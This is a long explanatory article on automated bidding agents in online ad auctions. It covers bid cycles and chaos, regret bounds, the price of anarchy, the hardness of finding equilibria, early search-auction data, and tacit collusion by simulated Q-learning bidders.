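Most of the open exchange now uses first-price auctions, so this type of cycle is less of a concern there than the second-price examples might suggest. But the proof covers only agents that use a single multiplier, not those that shade each bid based on rivals' recent bids.

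### From cycles to chaos

Cycles and quasi-periodic motion are predictable because a small error in measuring today's multipliers leads to only a modest error in next month's forecast. In a chaotic system, small differences grow exponentially, so two markets that start out almost identical soon behave very differently.

*Chaos in Autobidding Auctions* (Anagnostides, Gemp and colleagues, 2026) shows that the same model can behave chaotically. The paper proves that a market of agents can imitate a broad class of systems, including Chua's circuit, a simple electronic circuit whose voltages and current vary chaotically. Three of the multipliers stand for the circuit's two voltages and its current.

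One obstacle is that competing agents mostly push each other's multipliers down, while some parts of the circuit push each other up. Anagnostides and colleagues get around this by adding mirror agents. If an agent's multiplier is m, its mirror's multiplier m̄ follows

dm̄/dt = λ(3 − m − m̄)

so it moves toward 3 − m, and moves faster if λ is larger. When m is 1.4, for example, the mirror heads for 1.6. If m rises, the mirror's multiplier falls, and any agent competing with the mirror pays less and can raise its own multiplier. The first agent has in effect pushed another agent up. The circuit also has a component whose response changes abruptly at certain voltages. To reproduce it, Anagnostides and colleagues choose a set of impressions with carefully spaced reserve prices, which gives an agent's slack the right shape as its multiplier changes.

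The proof shows that the multipliers change at almost the same rates as the quantities in the circuit, but small differences can add up, so it doesn't guarantee that the market is chaotic. Anagnostides and colleagues therefore tested the market numerically and found that a tiny gap between two paths doubled about every five units of the model's time. The market also appeared to meet the geometric condition used in a 1997 computer-assisted proof of chaos in the original circuit, but they did not fully prove that the market is chaotic.

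### Chaos from large steps

The model so far lets multipliers change continuously, but real agents update at intervals and can overshoot. Anagnostides and colleagues show how this leads to chaos with just two agents. Each values its favorite impression at v cents and the other at 1 cent, and both start with the same multiplier m. Each wins its favorite for m cents, which leaves a slack of v − m. If the agents change their multipliers by a percentage that depends on slack, the next multiplier is

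m·exp(η(v − m))

where η is the step size. Take v = 2 and η = ln 3, about 1.10. At a multiplier of 1, an agent has a slack of 1 cent, so it triples its multiplier to 3. It now pays 3 cents for something worth 2, so its slack is −1 and it divides its multiplier by 3. It is back at 1, and the two values alternate forever.

The behavior depends on the step size.

| Step size η (with v = 2) | What the multiplier does |
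|---|---|
| 0.9 | Settles at 2 |
| ln 3 ≈ 1.10 | Alternates between 1 and 3 |
| 1.5 | Moves irregularly in simulation |
| ln 5 ≈ 1.61 or more | Provably chaotic |

At η = ln 5, a multiplier that starts at 1 goes to 5, 0.04, 0.94, 5.18, 0.03, 0.73 and 5.63. It keeps rising and falling, but by different amounts each time. The proof of chaos shows that for steps this large, some starting point returns to itself after exactly three updates. Tien-Yien Li and James Yorke proved in 1975 that a continuous rule of this kind with a three-step cycle also has cycles of every other length. It also has infinitely many starting points whose paths keep coming together and separating without settling into a cycle. Such points can be so rare that a random start would almost never hit one, so this form of chaos may not always be visible in practice.

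### When chaos costs money

In the two-agent example, chaos doesn't affect average revenue or the total value the agents win. Both agents have the same multiplier, so each always wins its favorite and total value stays at 4 cents per round. Revenue varies but averages 4 cents, the same as in equilibrium. When the multipliers alternate between 1 and 3, for instance, the seller collects 2 cents in one round and 6 in the next.

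Anagnostides and colleagues also give an example in which chaos does cost money. A single agent faces many small impressions of equal value, with reserve prices spread evenly from zero upward. An agent with multiplier m buys everything priced below m, which brings m units of value and costs m²/2. In equilibrium, m is 2, and both value and revenue are 2 units per round. If the agent adds its slack times the step size to its multiplier, large steps produce the logistic map, a textbook example of chaos. Average value and revenue then fall well below 2.

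The cost rises with the square of m, so the agent pays more for extra impressions when m is high than it saves when m is low by the same amount. To meet its target, it therefore has to buy less on average. Known properties of the logistic map imply that at the largest step this example allows, average value and revenue are both about 1.33 units, a third below equilibrium. The swings changed only the prices in the two-agent example, but here they also change how much the agent buys, and the impressions it skips when m is low go unsold.

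### How realistic are these markets?

The models leave out much of a real ad market. The agents know every value exactly, their targets never change, and the same impressions return in every round. In practice, traffic varies by the hour, sales data come in late and advertisers change their settings. These disturbances could hide a cycle, break it up or make it worse. The market that imitates Chua's circuit also requires very particular values and reserve prices, and nobody has shown how often similar markets occur by chance.

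The two-agent chaos is especially fragile. It depends on both agents starting with exactly the same multiplier and on updates that can multiply a bid by five. It also disappears if multipliers can't go below 1. In the example with η = ln 5, that floor makes the irregular sequence alternate between 1 and 5. A floor of 1 makes sense for an agent that has only a return target, since bidding less than an impression is worth in a second-price auction can only make it miss impressions that would have sold for less than their value. But an agent with a tight budget often needs a multiplier below 1. The floor would also make no difference to the market based on Chua's circuit, where the main multipliers always stay between 1.1 and 1.9.

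The ring of three needs only three advertisers who each compete with one neighbor for their best customers and with the other for their second-best, with none of this fine-tuning. Yang, Kumar and Kroer (2026), in *Impossibility of No-Regret in Multi-Agent Bidding*, tested whether the cycle survives under more standard conditions. When they gave the three agents budgets and had them seek profit, the multipliers still cycled. They also replaced continuous adjustment with step-by-step updates using mirror descent, the family of methods behind many budget controllers. With a fixed step size, the multipliers kept oscillating. They then made the steps smaller for longer campaigns, in proportion to one over the square root of the number of auctions, which is the scaling used in the usual guarantees for a single agent. Every agent's regret still grew in proportion to the number of auctions.

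These are simulations too, but they make it harder to dismiss cycles as a side effect of oversized steps.

### Why cycling causes regret

Yang and colleagues prove that an agent whose multiplier keeps swinging must have high regret, provided its profit or value changes smoothly with its spending. They describe the agent by its shadow price μ, which moves in the opposite direction to its multiplier. Over T auctions,

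regret ≥ (σ/2) · Σ(μₜ − μ̄)² + μ*·(unspent budget) − Δ

where μ̄ is the average shadow price, μ* is the best fixed one in hindsight and σ measures how strongly spending responds to the shadow price. Δ is a small correction, never larger than the highest possible value of one impression. For an agent that stays within its budget, the middle term can't be negative. If the shadow price keeps cycling, the sum of squared deviations grows in proportion to T, and regret has to grow with it. The reason is much the same as in the reserve-price example: an agent with a swinging multiplier buys expensive impressions at some times and passes up cheaper ones at others.

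Yang and colleagues prove that no fast algorithm can guarantee every agent low regret at once in every second-price market, unless there are also fast algorithms for a class of problems called PPAD-hard. The class includes finding equilibria in general games, for which nobody knows a fast method. If none exists, then under any fast algorithm, at least one agent in some markets will have high regret or break its budget or return limit, even if a single platform coordinates all the multipliers. The result applies when the number of auctions isn't exponentially larger than the number of agents, which should be true of any real market.

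The algorithms described earlier guarantee a single agent low regret when market conditions are statistically stable. In Yang and colleagues' model, the impressions are stable, and only the agents' own adjustments make prices unstable. A platform therefore can't guarantee low regret to all its advertisers at once, though it could guarantee it to each of them in a market that didn't react. But this is a worst-case result, and it doesn't show how many real markets are that difficult. It also concerns each agent's own outcome, and researchers have proved that some markets keep a minimum share of the best total value even if bids never settle.

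### Conditions that bring bids to rest

The best-known early convergence result is from 2007, when Christian Borgs, Jennifer Chayes and colleagues studied agents that follow a simple budget rule. After each round, an agent lowers its multiplier by a fixed percentage if it has spent too much, and otherwise raises it by a similar percentage, up to a maximum of 1. According to Aggarwal and colleagues, the 2007 team proved that multipliers converge in first-price auctions with small random changes to the bids, which smooth out the jumps that occur when two bids are nearly tied. For second-price auctions, the team had only numerical experiments.

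Balseiro and Gur proved in 2019 that their adaptive pacing rule can also converge in second-price auctions if spending satisfies a condition called strong monotonicity. Roughly, when agents change how much they lower their bids, those that lower them more must, on balance, spend less. This can fail in the ring of three because, as long as each agent keeps winning its favorite, its spending depends on a neighbor's multiplier and not on its own. Yang and colleagues note that the condition involves all bidders jointly and fails in many markets.

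*Pacing Equilibria in Abstract Mechanisms* (Afiouni and Kroer, 2026) extends the 2007 result beyond first-price auctions for single items. The proof covers any system in which each agent's payment rises by enough when everyone scales up their bids together, and in which lower rival bids never reduce what an agent pays. It again smooths the bids with small random changes and requires small steps. Given enough time, every agent then stays close to its budget, and none holds its bids down without good reason. Second-price auctions don't qualify because a lower rival bid reduces the winner's price, which is also how changes travel around the ring of three.

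For a different update rule, Afiouni and Kroer need only the weaker condition that an agent's payment responds enough to its own bid. They prove convergence on average, meaning that average spending stays close to the budget and the share of rounds in which an agent needlessly bids too low shrinks toward zero. The multipliers may still keep moving.

They also simulated the 2007 rule in markets of 10 to 30 buyers. Some markets sold ranked ad positions at first-price rates, and others divided each item among buyers in proportion to their bids. The average overspend fell below 10% of budget within about a quarter of the proof's time bound. These markets were synthetic, and the agents again used a single multiplier.

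### Bid cycles in early search auctions

The best field record of cycling comes from first-price auctions, where theory predicts that multipliers will settle. Overture, a search advertising company that Yahoo bought in 2003, sold ranked positions next to search results and charged advertisers what they bid for each click. Edelman and Ostrovsky (2007) obtained every bid in 1,000 of Overture's top keyword markets from June 2002 to June 2003 for *Strategic bidder behavior in sponsored search auctions*.

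Some advertisers used Overture's bidding software, called an autobidder. The advertiser entered the most it would pay for a click, and the autobidder raised the bid a cent at a time to get the highest position available within that limit. It also lowered the bid whenever it could without losing the position.

Edelman and Ostrovsky explain the result with two advertisers who value a click at $0.60 and $0.80. They outbid each other by a cent at a time until the second bids $0.61. The first can't profitably go higher, so it drops to the minimum, say $0.05, and keeps the second position for much less. The second then needs only $0.06 to stay on top, so it drops too and the climb starts again. On a chart, the bids form a sawtooth. For one keyword on July 18, 2002, the top bids climbed to one advertiser's limit, fell to just above the third-place bid and climbed again, and this continued for a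 week. Edelman and Ostrovsky found this pattern for most keywords and most periods.

Overture's agents cycled in first-price auctions because they reacted directly to rival bids instead of scaling their values by a steady multiplier. Each agent always looked for the lowest bid that would hold the best position it could afford. The first-price convergence results don't cover such agents. Whether bids stabilize therefore depends on how the agents respond to the payment rule as well as on the rule itself.

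The cycles could also misallocate positions and reduce revenue. With two bidders, the advertiser that valued the top position more held it only about half the time. If there were a single position and the price spent equal time at every level between $0.05 and $0.60, it would average about $0.33, while a second-price auction with truthful bids would bring in $0.60. To estimate the effect on revenue, Edelman and Ostrovsky compared Overture's auctions with a rule that charges each advertiser for the value its presence costs the others. They assumed that advertisers would bid truthfully under this rule, and took each advertiser's highest bid in a week as its value. Under the rule, revenue would have been 7% to 9% higher for keywords with at least ten bidders on average, but roughly a quarter to a third lower across all keywords. Both estimates probably understate revenue under the rule, since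 an advertiser's true value may be above its highest bid.

By 2005, Google and Yahoo had both moved to rules based on second prices. Edelman and Ostrovsky recorded the top ad for ten search phrases on each site about every seven minutes for nearly two weeks. On both sites, the median time before the top ad changed was 14 minutes. On Yahoo, two websites repeatedly swapped the top position for "mesothelioma" over one afternoon, while the same company stayed on top for "car rent" throughout. Edelman and Ostrovsky suspected bidding cycles, but they couldn't see the bids or rule out a technical cause.

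Zhang and Feng's *Cyclical Bid Adjustments in Search-Engine Advertising* (2011) includes bids from a second-price market. It compares one keyword on Overture in 2002 with one on Baidu, China's largest search engine, in the spring and summer of 2009. Bids for both rose in small steps and then collapsed. In a second-price auction, the advertiser in second place can raise the leader's price at almost no cost to itself by bidding a cent below the leader. Once the top position becomes too expensive, the leader may drop to the minimum bid, and the climb starts again. Zhang and Feng's model predicts such cycles when the two advertisers value clicks similarly, but they stress that their data don't prove the model. One keyword from each site is also too few to establish how common cycles were.

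### Evidence on today's agents

No public data appear to show cycles among today's bidding agents. The recent work on rings and chaos relies on mathematics and simulated markets. The overshooting at Snap occurred in live auctions, but the tests there didn't measure whether rival agents were driving one another's bids. The Overture records show that automated bidders can cycle for long periods with real money at stake, but those agents chased positions on individual keywords. A modern agent typically applies one multiplier to thousands of different impressions and often can't see what its rivals bid.

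A closed platform that runs its advertisers' agents could look for cycles directly because it has a record of every multiplier. Yang and colleagues suggest that platforms monitor how much the multipliers fluctuate, as a simple warning sign of regret. An outside DSP sees only its own bids and results, so it would have trouble telling a cycle among its rivals from an ordinary change in prices.

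## How much value is lost when agents bid against each other?

An auction works best when each impression goes to the advertiser that values it most. Bidding agents can prevent this because each agent multiplies the impression's value to its advertiser by a multiplier to set its bid. An agent with a multiplier of 3 will outbid an agent with a multiplier of 1, even if the impression is worth twice as much to the second agent's advertiser.

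Researchers usually measure the loss using liquid welfare, which is total value with each advertiser's share capped at what it could pay under its constraints. An advertiser with a $50 budget that wins impressions worth $80 counts for $50. Aggarwal and colleagues explain that the highest possible liquid welfare is also the most a seller could collect if it knew everything about the bidders. If agents have only return targets, and their values are scaled by those targets as before, liquid welfare equals total value.

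The price of anarchy is the best achievable liquid welfare divided by the liquid welfare in the worst equilibrium. If it is 2, agents in equilibrium achieve at least half of the best achievable liquid welfare.

### Markets with several equilibria

In a pacing equilibrium, each agent scales its bids by one multiplier and has no reason to change it. *Tight Inapproximability of Pacing and Throttling Equilibria in Second-Price Auctions* (Liu, 2026) gives the conditions for agents with budgets in second-price auctions. No agent spends more than its budget, and any agent with money left over bids its full value. Agents that tie for an impression can share it, meaning each wins it with some probability.

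For agents with return targets, the last condition is that every agent has zero slack unless its multiplier has reached a set maximum. *Tight Inapproximability for Welfare-Maximizing Autobidding Equilibria* (Anagnostides, Gemp and colleagues, 2026) explains that without a maximum, an agent that always had slack would keep raising its multiplier forever. An equilibrium always exists under these rules, but if tied agents couldn't share, some markets would have no equilibrium, however the auction broke ties.

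A second-price market can have several equilibria because the agents set one another's prices. For example, two agents with return targets might have these values in cents.

| | Impression A | Impression B |
|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 | 10 | 1 |
| Agent 2 | 1 | 10 |

In one equilibrium, both multipliers are 10. Each agent wins its favorite and pays the other's bid of 10 cents, so neither has any slack. Total value is 20 cents, the most this market can produce.

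In another equilibrium, agent 1's multiplier is 11 and agent 2's is 1. Agent 1 bids 110 cents for A and 11 cents for B, while agent 2 bids 1 cent for A and 10 cents for B. Agent 1 wins both impressions and pays 11 cents in total, which is what they are worth to it. Agent 2 could win B only by paying 11 cents for something worth 10, so it wins nothing. Total value is 11 cents instead of 20. A third equilibrium reverses the roles.

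The efficient equilibrium is unstable. As in the smaller two-agent market in the previous section, any difference between the starting multipliers grows, so the agents can reach the wasteful outcome from ordinary starting points.

### Why the loss stops at half

If each agent values its favorite impression at v cents and the other at 1 cent, the wasteful equilibrium produces v + 1 cents of value and the best allocation produces 2v. The best allocation therefore produces 2v/(v + 1) times as much value, which is 1.33 when v is 2, 1.82 when v is 10 and 1.98 when v is 100, and approaches 2 as v grows.

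*Autobidding with Constraints* (Aggarwal, Badanidiyuru and Mehta, 2019) proves that the price of anarchy in second-price auctions is at most 2 for any number of agents with budgets, return targets or similar limits. It also uses a two-agent example to show that no better guarantee is possible.

*Towards Efficient Auctions in an Auto-bidding World* (Deng, Mao and colleagues, 2021) gives an argument for the case where agents have only return targets. An impression is misplaced if the winner isn't the advertiser that values it most. An agent with only a return target has no reason to use a multiplier below 1, so the advertiser that values a misplaced impression most must have bid at least its full value, and the winner paid at least that bid. The total paid for misplaced impressions is therefore at least what they would have been worth to the advertisers that value them most.

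Agents that meet their targets never pay more in total than the value they win. This gives

best total value ≤ value of well-placed impressions + payments for misplaced ones ≤ 2 × actual total value

In the example, A is well placed and worth 10 cents, while agent 1 paid 10 cents for the misplaced B. These amounts add up to 20 cents, less than twice the actual total of 11 cents.

### First-price auctions

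In first-price auctions, agents with only a return target and a single multiplier all end up bidding their values, so the highest value wins every impression and no value is lost. But an agent can often do better by choosing each bid separately. Liaw, Mehta and Perlroth (2022) analyze auctions where agents can do this in *Efficiency of non-truthful auctions under auto-bidding*.

Suppose impression A is worth 10 cents to agent 1 and nothing to agent 2, while B is worth 0.1 cents to agent 1 and 9.9 cents to agent 2. Agent 1 has no competition for A, so it wins with a bid of 0.1 cents. It then bids 10 cents for B, which agent 2 can't match without overpaying. Agent 1 pays 10.1 cents for 10.1 cents of value, so it meets its target. The total value is 10.1 cents, when it could have been 19.9 cents.

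Liaw and colleagues prove that the price of anarchy in first-price auctions is exactly 2, and that under mild assumptions no payment rule can improve on this if the highest bidder always wins. Shading each bid separately helps the individual agent but can reduce the market's total value by up to half. Agents that use a single multiplier for every bid, perhaps because they lack the data to do anything else, avoid this loss.

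The guarantee weakens when some bidders seek profit. These bidders bid less than an impression is worth to them, so another agent can win it for less than the loser's value, and the argument that payments cover the lost value no longer fully holds. Aggarwal and colleagues report that the price of anarchy in first-price auctions with both value-seeking and profit-seeking bidders is about 2.188, which guarantees about 46% of the best total. *Optimal Type-Dependent Liquid Welfare Guarantees for Autobidding Agents with Budgets* (2025) extends the analysis to agents whose goals lie anywhere between maximizing value and maximizing profit.

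According to *Nash Equilibria in Auctions with Pacing Strategies* (Filos-Ratsikas, Kokkalis and Latifian, 2026), if all bidders seek profit and each must use one multiplier, the best possible total value is at most e/(e − 1), or about 1.58, times the total at any equilibrium. Every equilibrium therefore achieves at least about 63% of the best total, and in some markets even the best equilibrium does no better. Other markets have no equilibrium, including some with just two bidders and two items.

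In theory, budgets can make the loss much larger. Aggarwal and colleagues cite a proof that when agents have both budgets and return targets, the price of anarchy in first-price auctions can be as high as the number of agents. It returns to 2 if no advertiser values a single impression at more than its entire budget, which is a safe assumption for most ads.

### Auctions with an element of chance

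An auction can have a price of anarchy below 2 if the highest bidder doesn't always win. In *Auction Design in an Auto-bidding Setting*, Mehta (2022) designed a randomized auction with a price of anarchy of about 1.896 for two bidders. Liaw and colleagues lowered this to 1.8 by adding randomness to a first-price auction, in which the winner pays its own bid. In their design, a bidder is certain to win only if its bid is at least 1.4 times the other's. Equal bids each have a 50% chance of winning, and a bid 20% higher than the other wins about 77% of the time.

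To be sure of taking an impression from its rival, an agent must now bid at least 1.4 times what the impression is worth to the rival. If it bid less, the rival could bid its own value and win some of the time. Each cent of value the rival loses this way therefore costs the winner at least 1.4 cents, and the winner's return target limits how often it can afford that. However, when bids are close, the bidder that values the impression less sometimes wins by chance.

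This advantage shrinks in larger markets. Liaw and colleagues prove that with 20 bidders, no auction that meets some natural conditions can guarantee more than about 55% of the best possible total value, and that this limit approaches 50% as more bidders join.

These limits apply when the auctioneer knows only the bids. An auctioneer that also knows each advertiser's values can guarantee more. Deng and colleagues add a boost to every bid, equal to c times the advertiser's value, and deduct the winner's boost from the price it pays. This guarantees (c + 1)/(c + 2) of the best total, or two-thirds when c is 1. The guaranteed share approaches 100% as c grows, but the seller's revenue approaches zero. In a second-price auction, an auctioneer that knows the values only approximately could set a personal reserve price for each bidder. If every reserve is between 80% and 100% of the bidder's value,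 the auction is guaranteed to achieve about 83% of the best total, according to results cited by Aggarwal and colleagues.

### The difficulty of finding an equilibrium

A pacing equilibrium always exists, but finding it may take an impractically long time. In second-price auctions, finding one is PPAD-hard, like the problems mentioned earlier. PPAD is a class of search problems in which a mathematical argument guarantees a solution, but following that argument to the solution can take exponentially many steps. A problem is PPAD-hard if a fast method for solving it would also give a fast method for every problem in the class.

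Liu proves that one kind of approximate equilibrium is also hard to find. In it, an agent may hold down its bids once it has spent some minimum share of its budget, instead of all of it. Earlier work had shown that the problem is PPAD-hard if this share is more than two-thirds, and Liu extends the result to any fixed share above zero, even 1%. Without a minimum, the problem is trivial because every agent can bid nothing. The same is true of throttling, where agents sit out auctions instead of lowering their bids.

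Liu builds a logic circuit out of bidders, as Paes Leme and colleagues did, but uses budgets instead of return targets. One agent's multiplier sets the price another pays. If the price is high, the second agent must bid below its full value to stay within its budget, and if the price is low, it must bid its full value. Finding an equilibrium then means finding a consistent set of signals for the whole circuit.

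The hardness result also limits what the agents can achieve by themselves, because if their adjustments always led to an equilibrium quickly, a computer could find one quickly by simulating them. But the result concerns the worst markets, which Liu constructs to prove it. According to Liu, other researchers have found fast methods for markets with a fixed number of bidders or a fixed number of goods.

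Anagnostides and colleagues study how hard it is to find a good equilibrium when agents have return targets. Any equilibrium achieves at least half of the best possible total value. They prove that finding one guaranteed to achieve noticeably more than half the value of the best equilibrium is NP-hard, so no fast method can do it unless P = NP. Deciding whether a market has any equilibrium with noticeably more than half of the best possible total value is also NP-hard. Earlier work had shown only that getting within some fixed factor of the best equilibrium is hard, and that factor might have been very close to 1.

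In the markets used for this proof, finding some equilibrium is easy, but choosing the best one means solving a logic puzzle. The markets contain many small contests like the two-agent example. Each is tied to one condition of the puzzle and ends efficiently only if that condition holds. A platform that controlled every multiplier would therefore have no fast, general way to steer its agents to a good equilibrium. Anagnostides and colleagues prove a weaker limit for agents that keep learning without settling. For a broad class of such agents, it is NP-hard to find a sequence of bids guaranteed to come within about 18% of the best total that any such sequence can reach.

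Equilibria are much easier to find under first-price pacing. *Revenue Guarantees in Autobidding Platforms* (Caragiannis, Ipsen and Skoulakis, 2026) describes an equilibrium in which each agent has a budget and one multiplier, each item sells at the highest bid, and any agent with money left bids its full value. Every market has exactly one such equilibrium. Standard methods can find it efficiently because it is the solution to a convex program, an optimization problem in which any locally best solution is also the best overall.

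Suppose two advertisers compete for a block of impressions. The first values it at $10 and has a budget of $6, while the second values it at $4 and has a budget of $4. In equilibrium, the first agent's multiplier is 0.6 and it buys the whole block for $6. A seller that could charge each buyer a different rate would earn $7.60, by selling 60% of the block at the first advertiser's full value and 40% at the second's. Caragiannis and colleagues prove that the equilibrium always earns the seller at least half as much as this personalized pricing. The equilibrium is easy to calculate only because the budget rule fixes the multipliers. Filos-Ratsikas and colleagues show that when profit-seeking bidders choose their own multipliers, even deciding whether an equilibrium exists is NP-complete, one of the hard problems described above.

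### When bids never settle

The argument about misplaced impressions doesn't require an equilibrium, so its guarantee can also cover agents that cycle or behave chaotically. In second-price auctions, it requires only that multipliers stay at 1 or higher and that agents meet their return targets over the period in question. As Deng and colleagues point out, this makes the guarantee useful in practice, where values change and agents may never converge. The three agents in a ring, for example, meet both conditions over a long enough period, so their cycle can't lose more than half of the best total value.

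Agents with budgets are harder to analyze because they often bid less than an impression is worth. Gaitonde and colleagues proved that if all of them use adaptive pacing, expected liquid welfare is still at least about half of the best possible. Their proof assumes that each round's values come from the same distribution. Aggarwal and colleagues stress that the proof doesn't require the bidding to converge, or even an equilibrium to exist.

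The idea follows from the pacing rule, under which an agent bids its value divided by 1 + μ and adjusts μ to its spending. When μ is zero, the agent bids its full value, so anyone who beats it pays at least that much, as in the earlier argument. When μ rises above zero and later returns to zero, its increases and decreases cancel out, so the agent must have spent about its per-auction budget on average over that stretch. Liquid welfare caps the advertiser's share at its budget, so even the best allocation could not be expected to gain much more from this advertiser over the stretch than the advertiser paid.

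The best total is therefore at most the liquid welfare the agents achieved plus the payments they made. Payments never exceed liquid welfare, so the agents achieved at least half of the best total, apart from small errors that matter less as the campaign gets longer.

According to Aggarwal and colleagues, Lucier and colleagues proved a similar guarantee of one-half for agents that maximize value under both a budget and a return target. Both results assume that all agents follow a particular type of algorithm. Rival firms on the open exchange write their own software, so a result by Giannis Fikioris and Éva Tardos may be more relevant. It guarantees a share of about 41% even when agents with budgets use different algorithms, provided each does about as well as the best fixed multiplier in hindsight. The spend-or-save dilemma means that no algorithm can always meet this condition.

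### What a guarantee of half leaves out

A guarantee about total value does not protect any single advertiser. In the two-agent example, agent 2 wins nothing, though the best allocation would give it 10 cents of value. The market still achieves 55% of the best total. The guarantee would also hold if prices swung widely every hour.

When every agent's return target is binding, total payments equal total value, so any lost value also reduces the seller's revenue. In the example, the seller collects 11 cents in the wasteful equilibrium and 20 in the efficient one. But an agent that faces little competition in a second-price auction may pay almost nothing, even for highly valuable impressions. Anagnostides and colleagues prove that finding an equilibrium with any fixed fraction of the highest equilibrium revenue is NP-hard, which implies that one equilibrium can yield many times as much revenue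 as another in the same market.

Liquid welfare also leaves out the effect on people who see the ads. An annoying ad may harm users more than it benefits the advertiser. Aggarwal and colleagues cite a proof that when harm to users is counted, the price of anarchy in second-price auctions has no upper limit, though suitable reserve prices can restore a limit. All these results also take advertisers' stated budgets and targets as given, and advertisers may have reasons to misstate them.

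### Typical losses

Losses close to half require extreme differences between advertisers. In the two-agent example, the wasteful equilibrium loses 45% of the best total when each agent values its favorite impression ten times as much as the other. The loss is 25% when the ratio is 2, and 8% when it is 1.2. If all agents in a second-price market had the same multiplier, the agent that valued an impression most would always win it, and no value would be lost.

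Deng, Mao and colleagues (2023), in *Non-uniform Bid-scaling and Equilibria for Different Auctions*, warn that a simulated market of similar bidders may show almost no loss simply because their multipliers end up nearly equal. They therefore created varied synthetic advertisers and searches, so that an advertiser might value one group of searches highly and another very little. Across about 4.5 trillion simulation runs, first-price auctions produced more total value and more profit for the seller than two auction types based on second prices.

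Deng and colleagues also let agents use separate multipliers for different groups of searches. The more finely agents adjusted their bids in first-price auctions, the less total value the market produced, as the theory suggests. First-price auctions still produced more value than second-price auctions, even though their worst-case guarantee is no better once agents can adjust bids freely. Worst-case guarantees are therefore a poor guide to which auction will do better in a typical market.

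Deng and colleagues found in 2021 tests that well-chosen boosts increased both total value and revenue, which implies that the agents had been losing some value without them. No public data appear to show how large the loss is in a live ad market. Measuring it would require knowing what each impression was worth to the advertisers that did not win it. A closed platform has its own estimates of those values, but on the open exchange those estimates are spread across competing firms.

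## Do bidding agents learn to keep prices low together?

Bidding agents could gain by competing less. If two advertisers value an impression at $6 CPM and both bid $2, each wins about half the time and pays a third of what the impression is worth to it. This is normally unstable, because either bidder could offer $2.01 and win every time. In tacit collusion, bidders keep prices below the competitive level anyway, without any agreement or communication between them. Antitrust law generally prohibits collusion only when there is an agreement, so it may not cover agents that learn to collude by themselves.

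The worry that software could learn to collude goes back to a 2020 study by Emilio Calvano and colleagues, who simulated two sellers that set prices with an algorithm called Q-learning. According to Nisan and Zerah (2026), in *Domination-Avoiding Learning Agents Cannot Collude*, the sellers typically captured about 70% of the gap between competitive and monopoly profits. *Who Leads and Who Collects* (2026) adds that the algorithms learned to punish a rival that cut its price and then return to the high price. In an ad auction, the bidders are buyers, so collusion would keep prices too low and hurt the seller of the ad space.

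### How Q-learning works

A Q-learning agent keeps a score for each bid it can make. The score estimates how much the agent will earn from now on if it makes that bid next. The agent usually makes the bid with the highest score, but now and then it tries one at random. After each auction, it updates the score of the bid b that it made:

Q(b) ← (1 − α)·Q(b) + α·(r + γ·max Q)

Here r is the profit from the auction and max Q is the highest score the agent currently has for any bid. The learning rate α sets how quickly new results replace old ones, and the discount factor γ sets how much weight the agent gives to later auctions.

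*Artificial Intelligence and Auction Design* (Banchio and Skrzypacz, 2022) sets α to 0.05 and γ to 0.99. Suppose two of its agents each value an item at 1 and keep bidding 0.30 in first-price auctions. Each wins half the time and earns 0.70 per win, or 0.35 per auction on average, so its score for bidding 0.30 settles around 0.35/(1 − 0.99) = 35. A win then raises that score to about 35.02, and a loss lowers it to about 34.98. The scores for all other bids stay the same, even if they are out of date.

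### Low bids in simulated first-price auctions

Banchio and Skrzypacz had two such agents choose among 19 bids, from 0.05 to 0.95. They ran each experiment 1,000 times, with 1,000,000 auctions per run. If the agents met only once, both would bid 0.95 in equilibrium in either a first-price or a second-price auction. In second-price auctions, they learned to bid 0.95, and the seller earned that amount per auction. In first-price auctions, the seller earned only 0.24 on average, and the agents ended up at low bids that varied from run to run.

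Unlike the sellers in Calvano and colleagues' study, these agents had no memory of earlier bids, so they could not learn a rule such as punishing a rival for bidding more.

The standard theory of repeated games doesn't predict the gap between the two auctions either. If bidders can threaten to return to full competition, they can keep bids low about as easily under both rules. Taking turns to win is easier in second-price auctions. The bidder whose turn it is can bid 0.95 without paying more, which leaves almost no profit for a rival that breaks the arrangement.

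### Why the bids come back down

Banchio and Skrzypacz attribute the low bids to outdated scores. Suppose both agents bid 0.30 and one of them tries 0.35. That agent wins every auction and earns 0.65 each time, up from an average of 0.35, so it switches to bidding 0.35. The other agent now loses every time, so its score for 0.30 falls and it tries other bids until it also reaches 0.35.

The agents now split the auctions again, but each earns only 0.325 on average. The first agent's score for 0.30 still reflects earlier, better results because the agent hasn't used that bid since. As its score for 0.35 sinks, it goes back to 0.30. If the other agent also tries a lower bid around the same time, both return to the old level. When Banchio and Skrzypacz let the agents keep experimenting for 100 million auctions, the bids kept moving among several low levels.

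The payment rule affects how high the bids are when the two agents next bid the same amount. Suppose one agent bids 0.60 while the other is still at 0.30. In a first-price auction, the winner pays 0.60 and soon learns that 0.35 wins just as often for less. In a second-price auction, the winner pays 0.30 whether it bids 0.60 or 0.35, so it has no reason to lower its bid, and the other agent has to bid above 0.60 to start winning.

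Banchio and Skrzypacz tested several other explanations. The agents also became fully competitive when the winner paid a weighted average of the two bids, with nearly all the weight on the losing one. No bid is best against every rival under that rule, so the result counts against the explanation that second-price auctions are competitive because they are easier to learn, since bidding one's value in them is best whatever rivals do. Allowing the agents to experiment only with neighboring bids made little difference. When the agents started at 0.40, second-price bids climbed back to the competitive level while first-price bids stayed low. Adding an artificial pull toward lower bids produced low prices in second-price auctions too, which supports the idea that the winner's habit of shaving its bid keeps prices low.

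More competition helps the seller, but it does not always prevent low bids. With three agents, low bids in first-price auctions were harder to sustain, but they returned when γ rose to 0.999. Banchio and Skrzypacz also tested two agents alongside an outside bidder that bid at random between 0 and 1. In first-price auctions, the two agents mostly bid 0.60 or 0.65, although both would have earned more at 0.50.

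### Telling bidders what it took to win

When Google moved its exchange to first-price auctions in 2019, it began telling bidders the lowest bid that would have won. Banchio and Skrzypacz simulated the effect of this information. An agent with it can work out what every possible bid would have earned and update all its scores after each auction.

In the example above, once the rival bids 0.35, the agent lowers its score for 0.30 because that bid would lose every time. The agent then has no reason to go back to 0.30. In the simulations, first-price bids rose to around 0.90, close to the competitive level.

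The information helps only if agents use it this way. Banchio and Skrzypacz warn that agents that remember past bids could instead use it to monitor one another, and perhaps learn to take turns winning.

### Do the low bids survive other settings?

Bichler and colleagues reproduced the low first-price bids and then changed the agents' settings. In the original experiment, every bid starts with a very high score, which they set at 100. No bid can earn that much, so the agents keep trying new bids until all the scores have come down. When the scores started at zero and the agents kept experimenting at a constant rate, bids rose to the competitive level. Bids also came closer to that level when γ was 0.25, which made the agents care much less about the future. Revenue also rose when the two agents had different settings or faced more bidders.

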